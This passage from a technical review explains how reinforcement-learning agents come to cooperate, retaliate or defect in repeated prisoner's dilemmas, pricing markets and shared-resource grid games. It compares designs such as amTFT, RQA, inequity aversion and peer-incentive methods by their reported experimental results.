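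There is less evidence for networks than for tabular Q-learners. Bertrand and colleagues show five runs, all in self-play. The text of their paper gives a discount factor of 0.6 for all experiments, but the list of settings for this one gives 0.8. Both values are well above Pavlov's threshold of 0.125. The experiment supports the claim that a network can find Pavlov from a defecting start, but it gives little idea of how often separately trained networks would do so.

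### Cooperation without retaliation

Q-learners can also cooperate when they have no memory and cannot retaliate. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, studied learners that keep no record of the previous round and have only one estimate for each move. In the prisoner's dilemma, that means one for cooperating and one for defecting. Pairs of these learners can cooperate much of the time, in irregular cycles.

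The mechanism is easiest to follow with the standard payoffs and learners that maximize only the current round's reward (γ = 0). While both cooperate, each learner's estimate for cooperating is about 3. Occasional exploratory defections earn 5, so the estimate for defecting rises until one learner switches. Its co-player now earns 0 by cooperating and soon switches too. Both then earn 1 per round, and the estimate for defecting falls. Neither learner cooperates against a defector often enough to correct its estimate for cooperating, which remains high from when both cooperated. Once the estimate for defecting falls below it, both go back to cooperating, and the cycle starts again.

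Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The learners explore independently, but each one's rewards depend on both players' moves, so their errors become correlated and they tend to switch at nearly the same time. The cycle depends on learners updating their estimates for a rarely used move more slowly than for a common one. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that the cycles disappear if learners update all their estimates at the same speed, for example by working out after each round what the other move would have earned. Such learners end up defecting in the prisoner's dilemma.

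This cooperation is not reciprocity, because a memoryless learner cannot make its next move depend on the last one. It drifts towards defection only as its estimates change, and it would do so whether the co-player had defected on purpose or by accident. A Pavlov player, by contrast, answers a lone defection in the next round, which gives a co-player that understands Pavlov a reason not to defect. Bertrand and colleagues note that the memoryless game has no resting point where learners value cooperating above defecting. At most they value the two equally, which produces partial cooperation, and Bertrand and colleagues describe this as an artefact of having no memory.

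### Learning to keep prices high

Economists study the same learners because sellers increasingly leave pricing to software. Two competing sellers face a social dilemma. Each gains customers by undercutting the other, but both earn more if both keep prices high. Cooperation between sellers harms their customers, and economists call it collusion, or tacit collusion if the sellers reach it without any agreement.

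The best-known experiment is in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), by Emilio Calvano and three colleagues. Two simulated firms sell similar products, and the cheaper one attracts more customers, but not all of them. Each firm has its own Q-learner, which observes both firms' prices from the previous round and chooses the next price from a fixed list. Its reward is the firm's profit.

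The experimenters measure the outcome by comparing the firms' average profit with the profit they would earn in the equilibrium of a single round and the profit they would earn if they set prices as one monopolist.

profit gain = (average profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

A profit gain of 0 means ordinary competition and 1 means perfect collusion. If each firm would earn 10 under competition and 20 under monopoly, firms that learn to earn 17 each have a profit gain of 0.7.

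Like collective return in a grid game, the profit gain measures how well the agents did but does not explain why. For example, with the payoffs at g = 1.8, two lose-shift players average 2.8 per round, a profit gain of (2.8 − 2)/(3.6 − 2) = 0.5. Yet either could do better by changing its policy, so their play does not deter defection.

The experimenters therefore added a forced-deviation test. They waited until the learners had settled, overrode one firm's algorithm to cut its price for one round, and then let both algorithms play on. If high prices depend on the threat of punishment, the other firm should respond by cutting its own price, and this should cost the first firm more than it gained from its cut. Prices should then recover, since a permanent price war would hurt both firms.

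Pavlov is a simple example of this pattern. If one of two cooperating Pavlov players is forced to defect once at g = 1.8, it earns 3.8 in that round, 2 in the next, and 3.6 again after that. At γ = 0.6, it gains 0.2 in the first round and loses 0.6 × 1.6 = 0.96 in the second, so defecting lowers its total discounted payoff by 0.76. According to Bertrand and colleagues, Q-learners sustained high prices by rewarding high prices and punishing low ones, both in the experiment of Calvano and colleagues and in a similar one by Timo Klein (2021), in which sellers take turns setting prices.

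### Objections to the pricing experiments

Q-learning is slow when the table is large, because the learner updates only one entry per round. A learner that remembers the last pair of moves has eight entries in the prisoner's dilemma. If two firms can each choose from 15 prices, there are 225 possible pairs to remember and 15 prices to choose from after each, which makes 3,375 entries. A firm that changed its price once a day would need 274 years for 100,000 rounds. Firms could avoid much of the wait by training their software in a simulated market first, but software trained that way has learned to collude with the simulated rival, and a real rival may respond differently.

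A related objection is that the results depend on how the programmer designed the learner. Banchio and Mantegazza give strong evidence for this, because the collusion they describe disappears when all moves have the same learning speed. They also cite simulations by John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2022) in which information about demand changed the prices that algorithms learned to set, and work on auctions in which extra feedback restored competition. Learning therefore does not inevitably lead to high prices. But firms have a reason to prefer profitable designs. Banchio and Mantegazza cite a model by Joseph Harrington (2022) in which a company that sells pricing software builds in a tendency to collude so that it can charge more for a licence.

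Researchers disagree most about whether the apparent punishment is strategic. High prices might instead be a mistake that persists because the algorithms explore too little. In the pricing model of Asker and colleagues, algorithms settled on high prices even though a lower price would have been better whatever the other firm charged. Banchio and Mantegazza prove that spontaneous coupling can sustain such prices without reward or punishment. Prices above the competitive level are therefore poor evidence of retaliation on their own.

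It does not settle the matter for learners that remember past prices, which can retaliate and which the forced-deviation test examines directly. For them, the doubt is whether the table entries that govern the response to a price cut are up to date, since cuts are rare after the learners have settled. A firm might respond with a low price because of an old estimate, even if a high price would now be better. Rarely tested entries can be badly misleading, as with Usui and Ueda's learner, which kept cooperating with grim trigger because it had tried defecting only once.

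A stricter test is whether the punishing firm's response is its best available move, given how the other firm plays. Pavlov passes this test in the prisoner's dilemma when γ is high enough. Bertrand and colleagues thus show that Q-learning can reach a policy whose punishment is worth carrying out, but only for a game with two moves and a shared table. They leave price competition to future work.

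The distinction matters for competition policy, even though customers pay more in both cases. An authority that looks only for patterns of reward and punishment would miss spontaneous coupling. Requiring algorithms to evaluate all possible prices equally might stop the coupling but not retaliation.

### Evidence from German petrol stations

In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2024), Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied a real market, German petrol stations, where pricing software that uses machine learning spread after 2017. As Bertrand and colleagues report the result, stations that adopted the software earned higher profit margins only where several competitors used such software.

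Pricing software might raise margins for innocent reasons, such as predicting demand better or responding faster to changes in cost. In that case, a station should benefit whether or not its neighbours also had the software. A gain that appears only when competitors also adopt the software suggests a change in how the stations compete.

The data cannot show how the change came about, because researchers could see prices at the pump but not the programs that set them. They could not tell whether the stations used Q-learning, whether one program had learned to punish another, or whether the suppliers had designed the software to avoid price wars. They even had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They also could not make a station cut its price to see how its neighbours responded, as experimenters can in a simulation. The study makes it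 more plausible that algorithmic pricing weakens competition outside the laboratory, but it is not a field test of learned reciprocity.

### Why other independent learners defect

In many experiments, independent learners that use policy-gradient methods instead of Q-learning end in mutual defection. These methods directly adjust the probability of each move in the direction that would have raised the return. The results are compatible with those for Q-learners because the experiments differ in several ways that affect whether cooperation can start.

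One difference is the payoffs. Pavlov's threshold is 1 in the standard prisoner's dilemma but only 0.125 in Bertrand and colleagues' example. Against a co-player that moves at random, cooperating earns 0.2 less per round than defecting in their example, compared with 1.5 less in the standard game. In their example with γ = 0.6, a co-player that always returns cooperation needs to punish only about 19 per cent of defections to make cooperation worthwhile, compared with 74 per cent in the standard game with γ = 0.9.

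A Q-learner keeps its old estimate of a move until it tries that move again, so an optimistic estimate of cooperation can survive a long run of mutual defection and eventually lead it to cooperate again. A basic policy-gradient learner keeps no such estimates. If its co-player does not yet respond to cooperation, each update makes the learner less likely to cooperate, which leaves it fewer chances to discover when the co-player has begun to reciprocate.

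Policy-gradient experiments often train two agents with separate parameters, so one may try cooperating while the other defects. In Bertrand and colleagues' setup, both agents share one Q-table, so their actions can differ only during exploration. Their theorems do not cover policy-gradient learners, even in self-play.

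## Independent deep learners in shared-resource games

In the prisoner's dilemma, an independent learner only has to choose whether to cooperate or defect. In a grid game, it also has to learn how to carry out that choice, for example by aiming a beam or cleaning a river. So either cooperation or defection may be harder to learn, whatever the payoffs are.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of independent deep Q-learners, each with its own small network, in two games. In Gathering, agents collect apples and can remove each other with a beam, and in Wolfpack, two wolves hunt a prey.

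The Gathering experiments varied how quickly apples grew back and how long a tagged agent stayed out of the game. Agents fired the tagging beam more often when apples were scarcer or removal lasted longer. These differences appeared early in training. When further training changed the firing rate, the rate almost always rose.

In Wolfpack, wolves hunted together more often when a joint capture earned a larger bonus, or when a second wolf could be farther away and still share the reward. Some pairs met first and then went after the prey, while in others one wolf found the prey and waited for its partner.

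In both grid games, more patient agents (those with higher discount factors) defected more. Patience has the opposite effect in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a high discount factor makes retaliation a stronger deterrent. In Gathering, firing takes time now but lets the shooter have the apples to itself later, so a patient agent that ignores how its co-player will respond has more reason to fire. The effect disappeared when apples grew back faster than one agent could collect them.

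Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering but more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues' explanation is that larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, this was hitting a moving rival rather than collecting apples in peace, and in Wolfpack it was hunting together rather than alone.

None of this is evidence of reciprocity. The networks received only the current view and had no memory of earlier ones, so an agent could not retaliate for a co-player's earlier attack.

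### From trained policies to a payoff matrix

Leibo and colleagues first sorted the trained policies into cooperators and defectors to find out which matrix games these environments resemble. In Gathering, the cooperators were trained with plentiful apples and brief removals, and the defectors with scarce apples and long removals. In Wolfpack, the cooperators were trained with a large bonus and a wide capture radius, and the defectors with a small bonus and a small radius.

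They then drew policies from the two groups, played them against each other for an episode, and entered the rewards in a two-by-two table. They repeated this with new draws until the averages settled. A table counted as a social dilemma if mutual cooperation earned a higher reward than mutual defection, than being exploited, and than the average of exploiting and being exploited. Agents also had to have a motive to defect, which could be greed or fear.

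Most of the social dilemmas found in Gathering were prisoner's dilemmas. Two aggressive agents take turns removing each other, so each gets some time alone with the apples, but a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one gets none. Wolfpack produced prisoner's dilemmas, Chicken and Stag Hunt, depending on the settings.

The same matrix can therefore describe both games, even though a larger network leads to more defection in one and less in the other. The matrix shows what each policy earns but not how hard that policy is to learn. It also treats a whole episode as a single move, so its average payoffs don't show how the agents respond to each other during the episode.

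### Twelve agents and one orchard

Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, studied larger groups in a forerunner of Commons Harvest, where apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby. An agent could tag another with a beam and put it out of the game for 25 steps. An agent trained alone learned to harvest sustainably. Twelve deep Q-learners trained together went through three phases:

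- For about 900 episodes, the agents moved clumsily and apples stayed plentiful. Tagging brought no visible benefit, so they stopped doing it.
- From then until about episode 1,500, the agents became so good at collecting apples that they stripped the orchard about halfway through each episode. At the low point they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
- After that, the agents learned to tag each other, first when apples were scarce and later when they were more plentiful. The total harvest recovered and slightly exceeded its original level.

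The harvest recovered because tagging kept some agents out of the orchard at any given moment, so fewer were eating the apples. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, the agents often exhausted the apples before the end of the episode. The experiments do not show that agents tagged those that overharvested and spared those that held back, which would be a form of reciprocity. An agent benefits from removing a rival regardless of how much that rival has eaten.

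In another experiment, only one of the twelve agents could tag. It drove the others out of a small territory, where it could keep the benefits of restraint for itself, and harvested there sustainably. It earned more than the others, while the rest of the map ran out of apples. When all agents could tag, maps with walled regions and single entrances produced more inequality than open maps, because one agent could guard a region.

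### Why restraint and cleaning are hard to discover

In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents in Harvest, a version of the same orchard game, and in Clean Up, where apples grow only if some agents clean a river. They replaced the time-out beam with one that takes 50 points from its target and 1 point from the agent that fires it. The agents learned by A3C, a policy-gradient method in which each agent also learns to estimate its future return. Agents rewarded only for their own apples failed to reach good collective outcomes in either game.

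The problem is partly the usual conflict of interest and partly credit assignment, the task of working out which earlier actions caused a reward. In Hughes and colleagues' version of Harvest, an empty spot with at least three apples nearby has a 5 per cent chance per step of growing a new one, so the average wait is 20 steps. The average wait is 50 steps with two apples nearby and 200 with one, and with none the apple never grows back. An agent that eats one of three apples gains 1 point immediately but adds 30 steps to the average wait at each empty spot that had only those three nearby. If five agents share the patch equally, the agent that ate the apple bears only a fifth of the loss from slower regrowth.

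Even that fifth is hard to detect, because the other four agents are also eating and the number of apples the agent finds later depends mostly on what they did. If it leaves an apple and a neighbour takes it, the agent gains nothing from its restraint. The agent that Perolat and colleagues trained alone had neither problem, since it suffered the full effect of its own overharvesting and no other agent changed how many apples it found later.

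In Clean Up, an agent that cleans only briefly may see no effect, because the river starts too dirty for apples to grow and new waste keeps arriving. If it cleans for longer, apples appear in an orchard that it may not be able to see, and agents already there can eat them first. To learn that cleaning leads to reward, the agent has to clean long enough, reach the orchard while apples remain, and connect the apple it eats with cleaning it did many steps earlier. Discounting is only a small part of the difficulty, since at a discount factor of 0.99, the usual setting in these experiments, an apple eaten 50 steps after cleaning still has 61% of the value of an immediate one.

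Cleaning alone may also bring no reward for an agent to discover. If apples grow only when several agents clean, the first cleaner gains nothing until enough others join it, however well it assigns credit.

### Guilt and envy

Hughes and colleagues responded by changing the reward. They borrowed a model from economics in which people dislike unequal outcomes. With N agents and rewards rᵢ, agent i receives

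uᵢ = rᵢ − α/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − β/(N − 1) Σⱼ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

The first sum penalizes an agent for being behind others, which one can think of as envy, and the second penalizes it for being ahead, or guilt. Because agents in a grid game earn rewards at different times, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. Their best results came with α = 5 and β = 0.05. With these weights, if one of five agents has a total of 10 and the others have 5, the penalty is 0.25 for the leader and 6.25 for each of the others.

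Guilt helped agents cooperate in Clean Up. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste, and the collective return was high. An agent that is ahead can reduce its guilt penalty by cleaning, because this produces apples for the others. Envy did not help, since fining a free-rider does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, envy helped much more than guilt, which helped only slightly. One envious agent among five was enough to increase the harvest, because it fined agents that took too many apples and they learned to take fewer. However, the fines cancelled out much of the gain from the larger harvest.

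The guilt penalty in Clean Up and the envy penalty in Harvest no longer helped when Hughes and colleagues delayed them. This supports their claim that the penalties work partly by giving agents an early signal of long-term harm. Because the penalties change both credit assignment and the conflict of interest, the result does not show how much each contributed to the selfish agents' failure.

### Rewards for influencing others

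*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) adds a reward for affecting what other agents do. After each move, the agent estimates the probability of each action its co-player could take, given that move. It compares this distribution with the average over all the moves it could have made. The reward is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how much they differ. If the co-player can turn left or right, and the agent's move raises the chance of a left turn from an average of 50 per cent to 90 per cent, the reward is about 0.37. If the move doesn't change the co-player's probabilities, the reward is 0.

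Jaques and colleagues tested three versions in groups of five. In the basic version, the agent could look up its co-players' policies. In the second, it earned the reward for influential messages, and in the third it had to predict its co-players' actions from observation. They report these final collective rewards:

| What agents were rewarded for | Clean Up | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| **Own apples only (A3C)** | 89 | 485 |
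| **Inequity aversion** | 275 | 750 |
| **Influence, basic** | 190 | 1,073 |
| **Influence, messages** | 166 | 951 |
| **Influence, predicted actions** | 392 | 588 |

All three versions did better than the selfish baseline, but none beat inequity aversion in both games. The comparison is rough because Jaques and colleagues took the inequity-aversion scores from the earlier work and report each of their own methods at its best settings over five runs. In Harvest they left out runs in which an agent never learned to collect apples, as Hughes and colleagues had done, because a group with one idle member does misleadingly well.

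The higher scores need not come from reciprocity. In one Clean Up group, the agent with the influence reward moved only to pursue apples, so its movements signalled the presence of apples that the others could not see. This signalling is useful, but it does not involve withdrawing cooperation from a free-rider. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent may be able to influence others in uncooperative ways.

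### Are designed motives legitimate?

One could object that "own apples only" is an arbitrary standard of self-interest. Designers choose every reward in these games, and people bring a sense of fairness to social dilemmas that may be a product of evolution. An agent penalized for inequality would then be as legitimate to study as one rewarded only for apples. Hughes and colleagues defend their method on similar grounds. They want to identify the individual biases that lead human groups to cooperate, and they reject training on the group's total reward because it assumes the altruism they are trying to explain.

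This defence is good if the aim is to model people or build cooperative agents. The results are still not evidence that agents pursuing only their own reward learn to reciprocate, because the extra reward already favours fairness or responsiveness. An evolved motive would also have to survive among agents without it. Guilt looks vulnerable, since Hughes and colleagues found guilty agents easy to exploit and needed most of the group to be guilty agents. They leave open whether evolution among learning agents would produce inequity aversion.

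In the experiment with one envious agent, the four co-players had ordinary, selfish rewards and learned restraint once overharvesting brought fines. Selfish agents can therefore learn to respond to punishment. They have much less reason to learn to punish, because the punisher loses reward with every fine it imposes, while the whole group benefits from the healthier orchard. Eccles and colleagues likewise had to build reciprocity into some agents before selfish ones in the same games began to cooperate.

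### Peer incentives under changing rewards

More recent methods let agents reward or penalise each other directly. Many of them use rewards and penalties of a fixed size, which stop working if the rewards in the environment change. In one such method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), the token must be worth at least 1 to secure cooperation in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and at least 10 if all payoffs become ten times as large.

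In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) propose DRIVE, a method in which the payments adjust automatically. An agent that has just done at least as well as it expected sends its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts that reward from its own recent average reward and sends back the difference. In a two-player game, the first agent adds the difference to its reward and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

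Suppose that a defector earns 5 against a co-player that has earned 0 in every round so far. The difference is −5, so the defector ends up with 0 and the cooperator with 5. The payoffs become:

| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 5, 0 |
| **Defect** | 0, 5 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating now earns more than defecting, whatever the co-player does. Altmann and colleagues' proof relies on this case, in which a cooperator is persistently exploited. A first defection after long mutual cooperation reduces the defector's reward much less. The cooperator's average is then still about 3 and the difference is about −2, so the defector keeps about 3, roughly what it would have earned by cooperating. Altmann and colleagues chose the average so that agents would respond to systematic exploitation and not to a single noisy result.

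The experimenters ran each method 20 times in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game with two and four agents, and Harvest with twelve. With constant rewards, DRIVE and MATE cooperated more than the other methods in the Coin Game and Harvest, with MATE slightly ahead in Harvest. The experimenters then made the rewards grow, shrink, jump or oscillate during training. DRIVE held its level except for brief dips when the oscillating rewards came close to zero. MATE usually got worse, sometimes falling below independent learners.

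Inequity aversion, with the weights from the 2018 experiments, never beat independent learning in the Coin Game under these changes. It also failed in the prisoner's dilemma with the original payoffs, because guilt at β = 0.05 lowers a lone defector's payoff only from 5 to 4.75, still far above the 3 for mutual cooperation. Guilt would remove the temptation to defect only if β were at least 0.4.

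DRIVE depends on agents following its rules. According to Altmann and colleagues, a defector that does not send its reward keeps the full 5 in that round, and its co-player gets 0. They argue that sending nothing also forfeits the benefits of the exchange, but a selfish agent free to choose would still have a reason to send nothing whenever it defects. As with guilt and influence, the cooperation comes from a changed reward, here through an exchange that the designers require.

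### How far independent learners get today

In 2018, selfish agents in Clean Up earned less than a quarter of what the best influence-rewarded group earned (89 against 392). The 2017 and 2018 experiments used small networks and older training methods, but Altmann and colleagues found a similar result in 2026. In Harvest with twelve agents, independent learners were less cooperative than agents trained with the best peer-incentive methods.

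Independent learners can therefore harvest efficiently, guard a territory and adapt to fines, but none of these experiments shows them preserving a shared resource by reciprocating each other's restraint.

It is less clear whether stronger independent learners would do better. The 2026 experiments use a basic policy-gradient method as the baseline. Altmann and colleagues argue that modern refinements would not solve the problem, because each agent would still maximise only its own return. Their argument addresses the conflict of interest but not the difficulty of learning. A more capable learner might discover that restraint is better in the long term, as the lone harvester did, or it might get better at taking apples from others, as the agents with larger networks did in Gathering.

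## Agents built to return cooperation and defection

Selfish agents often fail to discover reciprocity, even when conditions favour it. Lerer and Peysakhovich used policy gradient to train pairs of memory-one policies in repeated prisoner's dilemmas. The games lasted 20 rounds on average and began as if both players had just cooperated, but cooperation emerged reliably only when the payoffs left no temptation to defect. They therefore built reciprocity into the agent and had it learn only the skills it needed, such as collecting coins. Several later designs similarly build in reciprocity and leave the other skills to learning.

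### Switching between two trained policies

Lerer and Peysakhovich train two policies in self-play for their agent, approximate Markov tit-for-tat (amTFT). Each agent receives the sum of both agents' rewards when training the cooperative policy, and only its own reward when training the selfish one. When amTFT meets a new co-player, it starts with the cooperative policy and tracks what the co-player gains by defecting.

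After each move by the co-player, amTFT simulates the rest of the game many times. Half of the simulations start with the co-player's actual move, and half with the move that the cooperative policy would have made. Both agents then cooperate until the simulation ends. The difference in the co-player's average reward between the two halves is the debit for that move. Once the total debit passes a threshold, amTFT plays selfishly for k steps, with k large enough that the co-player loses more than α times that total. It then resets the total to zero and cooperates again, whatever the co-player did in the meantime.

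Take the standard prisoner's dilemma with a discount factor of 0.9, α = 1.5 and a threshold of 1. A co-player that defects once gets 5 instead of 3, and the simulations are otherwise identical, so the debit is 2. The punishment must cost it more than 1.5 × 2 = 3. Each round of mutual defection costs it 3 − 1 = 2:

- One round of punishment costs 2, which is too little.
- Two rounds cost 2 + 0.9 × 2 = 3.8, which is enough, so k = 2.

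The punishment starts one round after the defection, so the co-player's discounted loss is 0.9 × 3.8 = 3.42. The co-player gained 2 by defecting, so it ends up 1.42 worse off.

amTFT measures the gain from a move rather than the move itself, which matters in a grid game because a cooperator can take many routes to the same coin. Lerer and Peysakhovich also tested a grim-trigger agent that turned selfish forever once its co-player made a move the cooperative policy would not have made. Two grim-trigger agents scored 2 each in the Coin Game, the same as two selfish agents. Two amTFT agents scored 63 each, close to the 68 that two unconditional cooperators each scored.

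Against a selfish agent, amTFT scored −14 and an unconditional cooperator scored −56. amTFT's partner earned 65 by cooperating and 32 by playing selfishly, so cooperation was the better choice. But 32 is far more than selfish agents earned from each other, partly because amTFT keeps returning to cooperation after its partner defects.

The results are less clear in a version of the video game Pong in which a player who scores gains 1 point and the other player loses 2. Lerer and Peysakhovich report in their summary that amTFT's partner earned 2.5 points more by cooperating than by playing selfishly, but in their full table the partner gets −4 in both cases.

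Another experiment tested whether amTFT could teach a selfish learner to cooperate. In the Coin Game, a new learner paired with a fixed amTFT agent learned to cooperate, and both earned more as a result. Learners paired with a fixed cooperator or a fixed selfish agent learned to take coins of either colour. The experimenters tried the same test in Pong, but training was unstable.

### Reciprocity without knowing the co-player's rewards

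amTFT has to know the co-player's rewards to calculate the debit. In *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation*, Morri, Abusitta and colleagues (2026) propose a similar design, RQA, that estimates the co-player's interests from the agent's own rewards. It does this by estimating what the agent would earn if the two players swapped places.

To do this, the agent needs a model of how the co-player responds. One neural network summarises the co-player's past behaviour in a set of numbers, and another uses those numbers to predict the co-player's response to each move the agent might make. Training penalises wrong predictions and sudden changes in the summary.

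Let Q(a, b) be the return that the agent expects if it plays a and the co-player plays b, and let r(a) be the predicted response to a. Leaving out the state of the game, the cooperative and defecting Q-functions are

Q_C(a, b) = Q(a, b) + α_C Q(r(a), a)

Q_D(a, b) = Q(a, b) − α_D Q(r(a), a)

The weights α_C and α_D set how much the co-player's estimated return counts. The cooperative policy is optimized to raise that return, and the defecting policy to lower it.

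Morri and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5. For a single round with both weights at 1 and correct predictions, the values are:

| Own move, co-player's move | Own reward | Reward after swapping places | Q_C | Q_D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **C, C** | 3 | 3 | 6 | 0 |
| **D, C** | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| **C, D** | 0 | 4 | 4 | −4 |
| **D, D** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

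With Q_C, cooperating is better whether the agent expects cooperation (6 against 4) or defection (4 against 2), while defecting is better in both cases with Q_D. Neither policy reciprocates in this example, so reciprocity has to come from the rule for switching between them.

That rule uses a cumulative sum, a standard method for detecting a change in a series of measurements:

G ← max(0, G + δ)

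Here δ is how much less the co-player's actual move is worth to the agent than the move expected of a cooperator. In the example, a defection against a cooperating agent gives δ = 3 − 0 = 3. With a threshold of 5, the second defection in a row raises G to 6. The agent then resets G to 0, plays the defecting policy for K steps and returns to cooperation. G cannot fall below 0, so a co-player cannot build up credit for later defections. Unlike amTFT, RQA uses a fixed K, because it has no measure of how much the co-player gained.

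Morri and colleagues used only the cooperative policy in self-play. It reached the highest possible joint reward in all three of their matrix games and beat the other methods in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Clean Up on a 4×5 grid. Neither agent could switch to defection, so these results are not evidence of reciprocity. The unconditional policy was also easy to exploit. Against a selfish learner trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, it earned 0.7 per round in the prisoner's dilemma, while the learner earned 3.7.

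The experimenters then added the switch. In one version, they trained both RQA policies beforehand and froze them while the PPO learner trained. In the other, RQA and PPO learned at the same time. The games included the Traveler's Dilemma, in which each player names a number from 2 to 10. Equal numbers pay both players that amount. Otherwise the lower number pays its player 2 more than that number and the other player 2 less. Naming 9 against 10 therefore earns 11, and repeated undercutting leads to the only equilibrium, where both name 2. The joint rewards were:

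| Game | Two PPO learners | Frozen RQA with PPO | Learning RQA with PPO | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 2 | 5.99 | 5.99 | 6 |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 8.00 | 7.98 | 8 |
| **Traveler's Dilemma** | 14 | 19.3 | 16.8 | 20 |

A frozen RQA agent can therefore lead an ordinary learner to cooperate, at least in these games. The prisoner's dilemma result is the clearest, since only steady mutual cooperation brings the joint reward close to 6. In Stag Hunt, mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium, so a reliable partner may have mattered more than the threat of retaliation.

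Morri and colleagues did not test the frozen agent in CleanUp-Lite. The learning version discovered that it could punish its co-player with a beam that removes the target for five rounds. It fired the beam about 60,000 times during training, compared with 11,000 in cooperative self-play. PPO cleaned somewhat more dirt with this partner than with another PPO learner (189 units against 160). The joint reward was 16 with the switching agent, 18 with the unconditional cooperator, and 14 for two PPO learners. The differences are small relative to the variation over five runs, so there is no clear evidence that retaliation helped in this game.

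### Rewarding agents for reciprocating

Designers can also reward reciprocity and let the agent learn how to practise it. Eccles and colleagues did this with two kinds of agent, which they call innovators and imitators. An innovator is an ordinary selfish learner. An imitator gets its own reward minus a penalty proportional to

(imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)².

Niceness is a running total of how much an agent's recent actions have helped or harmed the other. Older actions count for less, so an action from 20 steps ago has about 36 per cent of its initial weight. In one version, the designers specify which actions count, such as cleaning the river in Clean Up. In the other, the imitator trains a network to predict how each of the innovator's actions changes the imitator's own future reward. It then uses the same network to judge its own actions.

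In the Coin Game, the network learned a sensible measure, giving an average score of −0.35 to taking the other player's coin and close to 0 to taking one's own. Both versions made the innovator take fewer of its partner's coins, but neither came close to the nearly perfect cooperation of amTFT. Eccles and colleagues think this is because amTFT switches sharply between two policies, which makes it easier for its co-player to learn the consequences of defecting.

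Imitators have the advantage of working in larger groups. Eccles and colleagues trained one innovator with four imitators in Clean Up and Harvest, and in both games the group earned much more than five selfish agents. In Clean Up, when the innovator went to the river and began cleaning, several imitators would join it. In Harvest, selfish agents picked their apples on average only a tenth of the way through the episode, whereas steady harvesting would have put the average at the halfway point. Groups with imitators also began to overharvest but later recovered.

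To check whether imitators were responding to the innovator, the experimenters trained another network to predict each agent's actions in Clean Up and measured how strongly one agent influenced another. The innovator's influence on the imitators was 0.97 with the hand-written measure of niceness and 0.35 with the learned one. Selfish agents' influence on each other was 0.27, so the evidence that imitators responded to the innovator is much weaker with the learned measure.

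Zhou, Hong and Kao (2024), in *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents*, reward the agent for answering each effect on its return with an effect of the same kind. Their agent, the Reciprocator, estimates how much the co-player's move raised or lowered its expected return, compared with the co-player's usual behaviour. It estimates its own influence on the co-player in the same way and keeps a balance:

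new balance = old balance + co-player's influence − own influence

reciprocal reward = old balance × own influence

Suppose that both players have cooperated half the time in the standard prisoner's dilemma, and ignore effects on later rounds. The co-player now defects while the Reciprocator cooperates. The Reciprocator gets 0 instead of an average of 1.5, so the co-player's influence is −1.5. The co-player gets 5 instead of an average of 3, so the Reciprocator's influence is 2. The balance starts at 0 and becomes −1.5 − 2 = −3.5. If the co-player cooperates in the next round and the Reciprocator defects, the Reciprocator's influence is −1.5 and it gets an extra reward of −3.5 × −1.5 = 5.25. If it cooperates instead, the extra reward is −5.25.

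In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, two independent learners earned −1.98 each. When an independent learner was paired with a Reciprocator instead, it earned −1.06 and the Reciprocator earned −1.03. In the Coin Game, an independent learner took a larger share of coins of its own colour when paired with a Reciprocator. Its total number of coins did not fall, so this was not just because the Reciprocator reached the coins first.

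In the prisoner's dilemma with sampled moves, however, the Reciprocator alternated between cooperating with the learner and exploiting it. Zhou and colleagues explain that a co-player's measured influence falls to 0 once it always cooperates, because the Reciprocator already expects it to. The ordinary reward then dominates, and the Reciprocator starts to defect. When the learner begins to defect too, the reciprocal reward grows again and restores cooperation.

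These results come from the designers' own experiments. Lee and colleagues have since re-run published methods of this kind and flagged those whose results they could not match.

### Defectors, noise, unequal roles and groups

The designs differ in what they need to observe and in how widely their designers tested them:

| Design | What it must observe | Tested against a fixed defector | Largest group tested |
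|---|---|---|---|
| **amTFT** | Co-player's moves and rewards, with a simulator of the game | Yes | 2 |
| **Imitators** | Co-player's situation and moves | No | 5 |
| **Reciprocator** | State of the game, co-player's moves and rewards | No | 2 |
| **RQA** | State of the game, co-player's moves | No | 2 |

Morri and colleagues say that RQA does not need access to the co-player's policy. But their formula for training the agent's own policy averages over the co-player's policy, so the agent would have to know or estimate it.

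The designs not tested against a fixed defector should still resist one to some extent. An imitator loses reward if it is much nicer than its co-player. A Reciprocator would learn to predict a constant defector's behaviour, so it would be left mainly with its ordinary reward, which favours defection. RQA would retaliate but, like amTFT, would lose reward each time it went back to cooperating.

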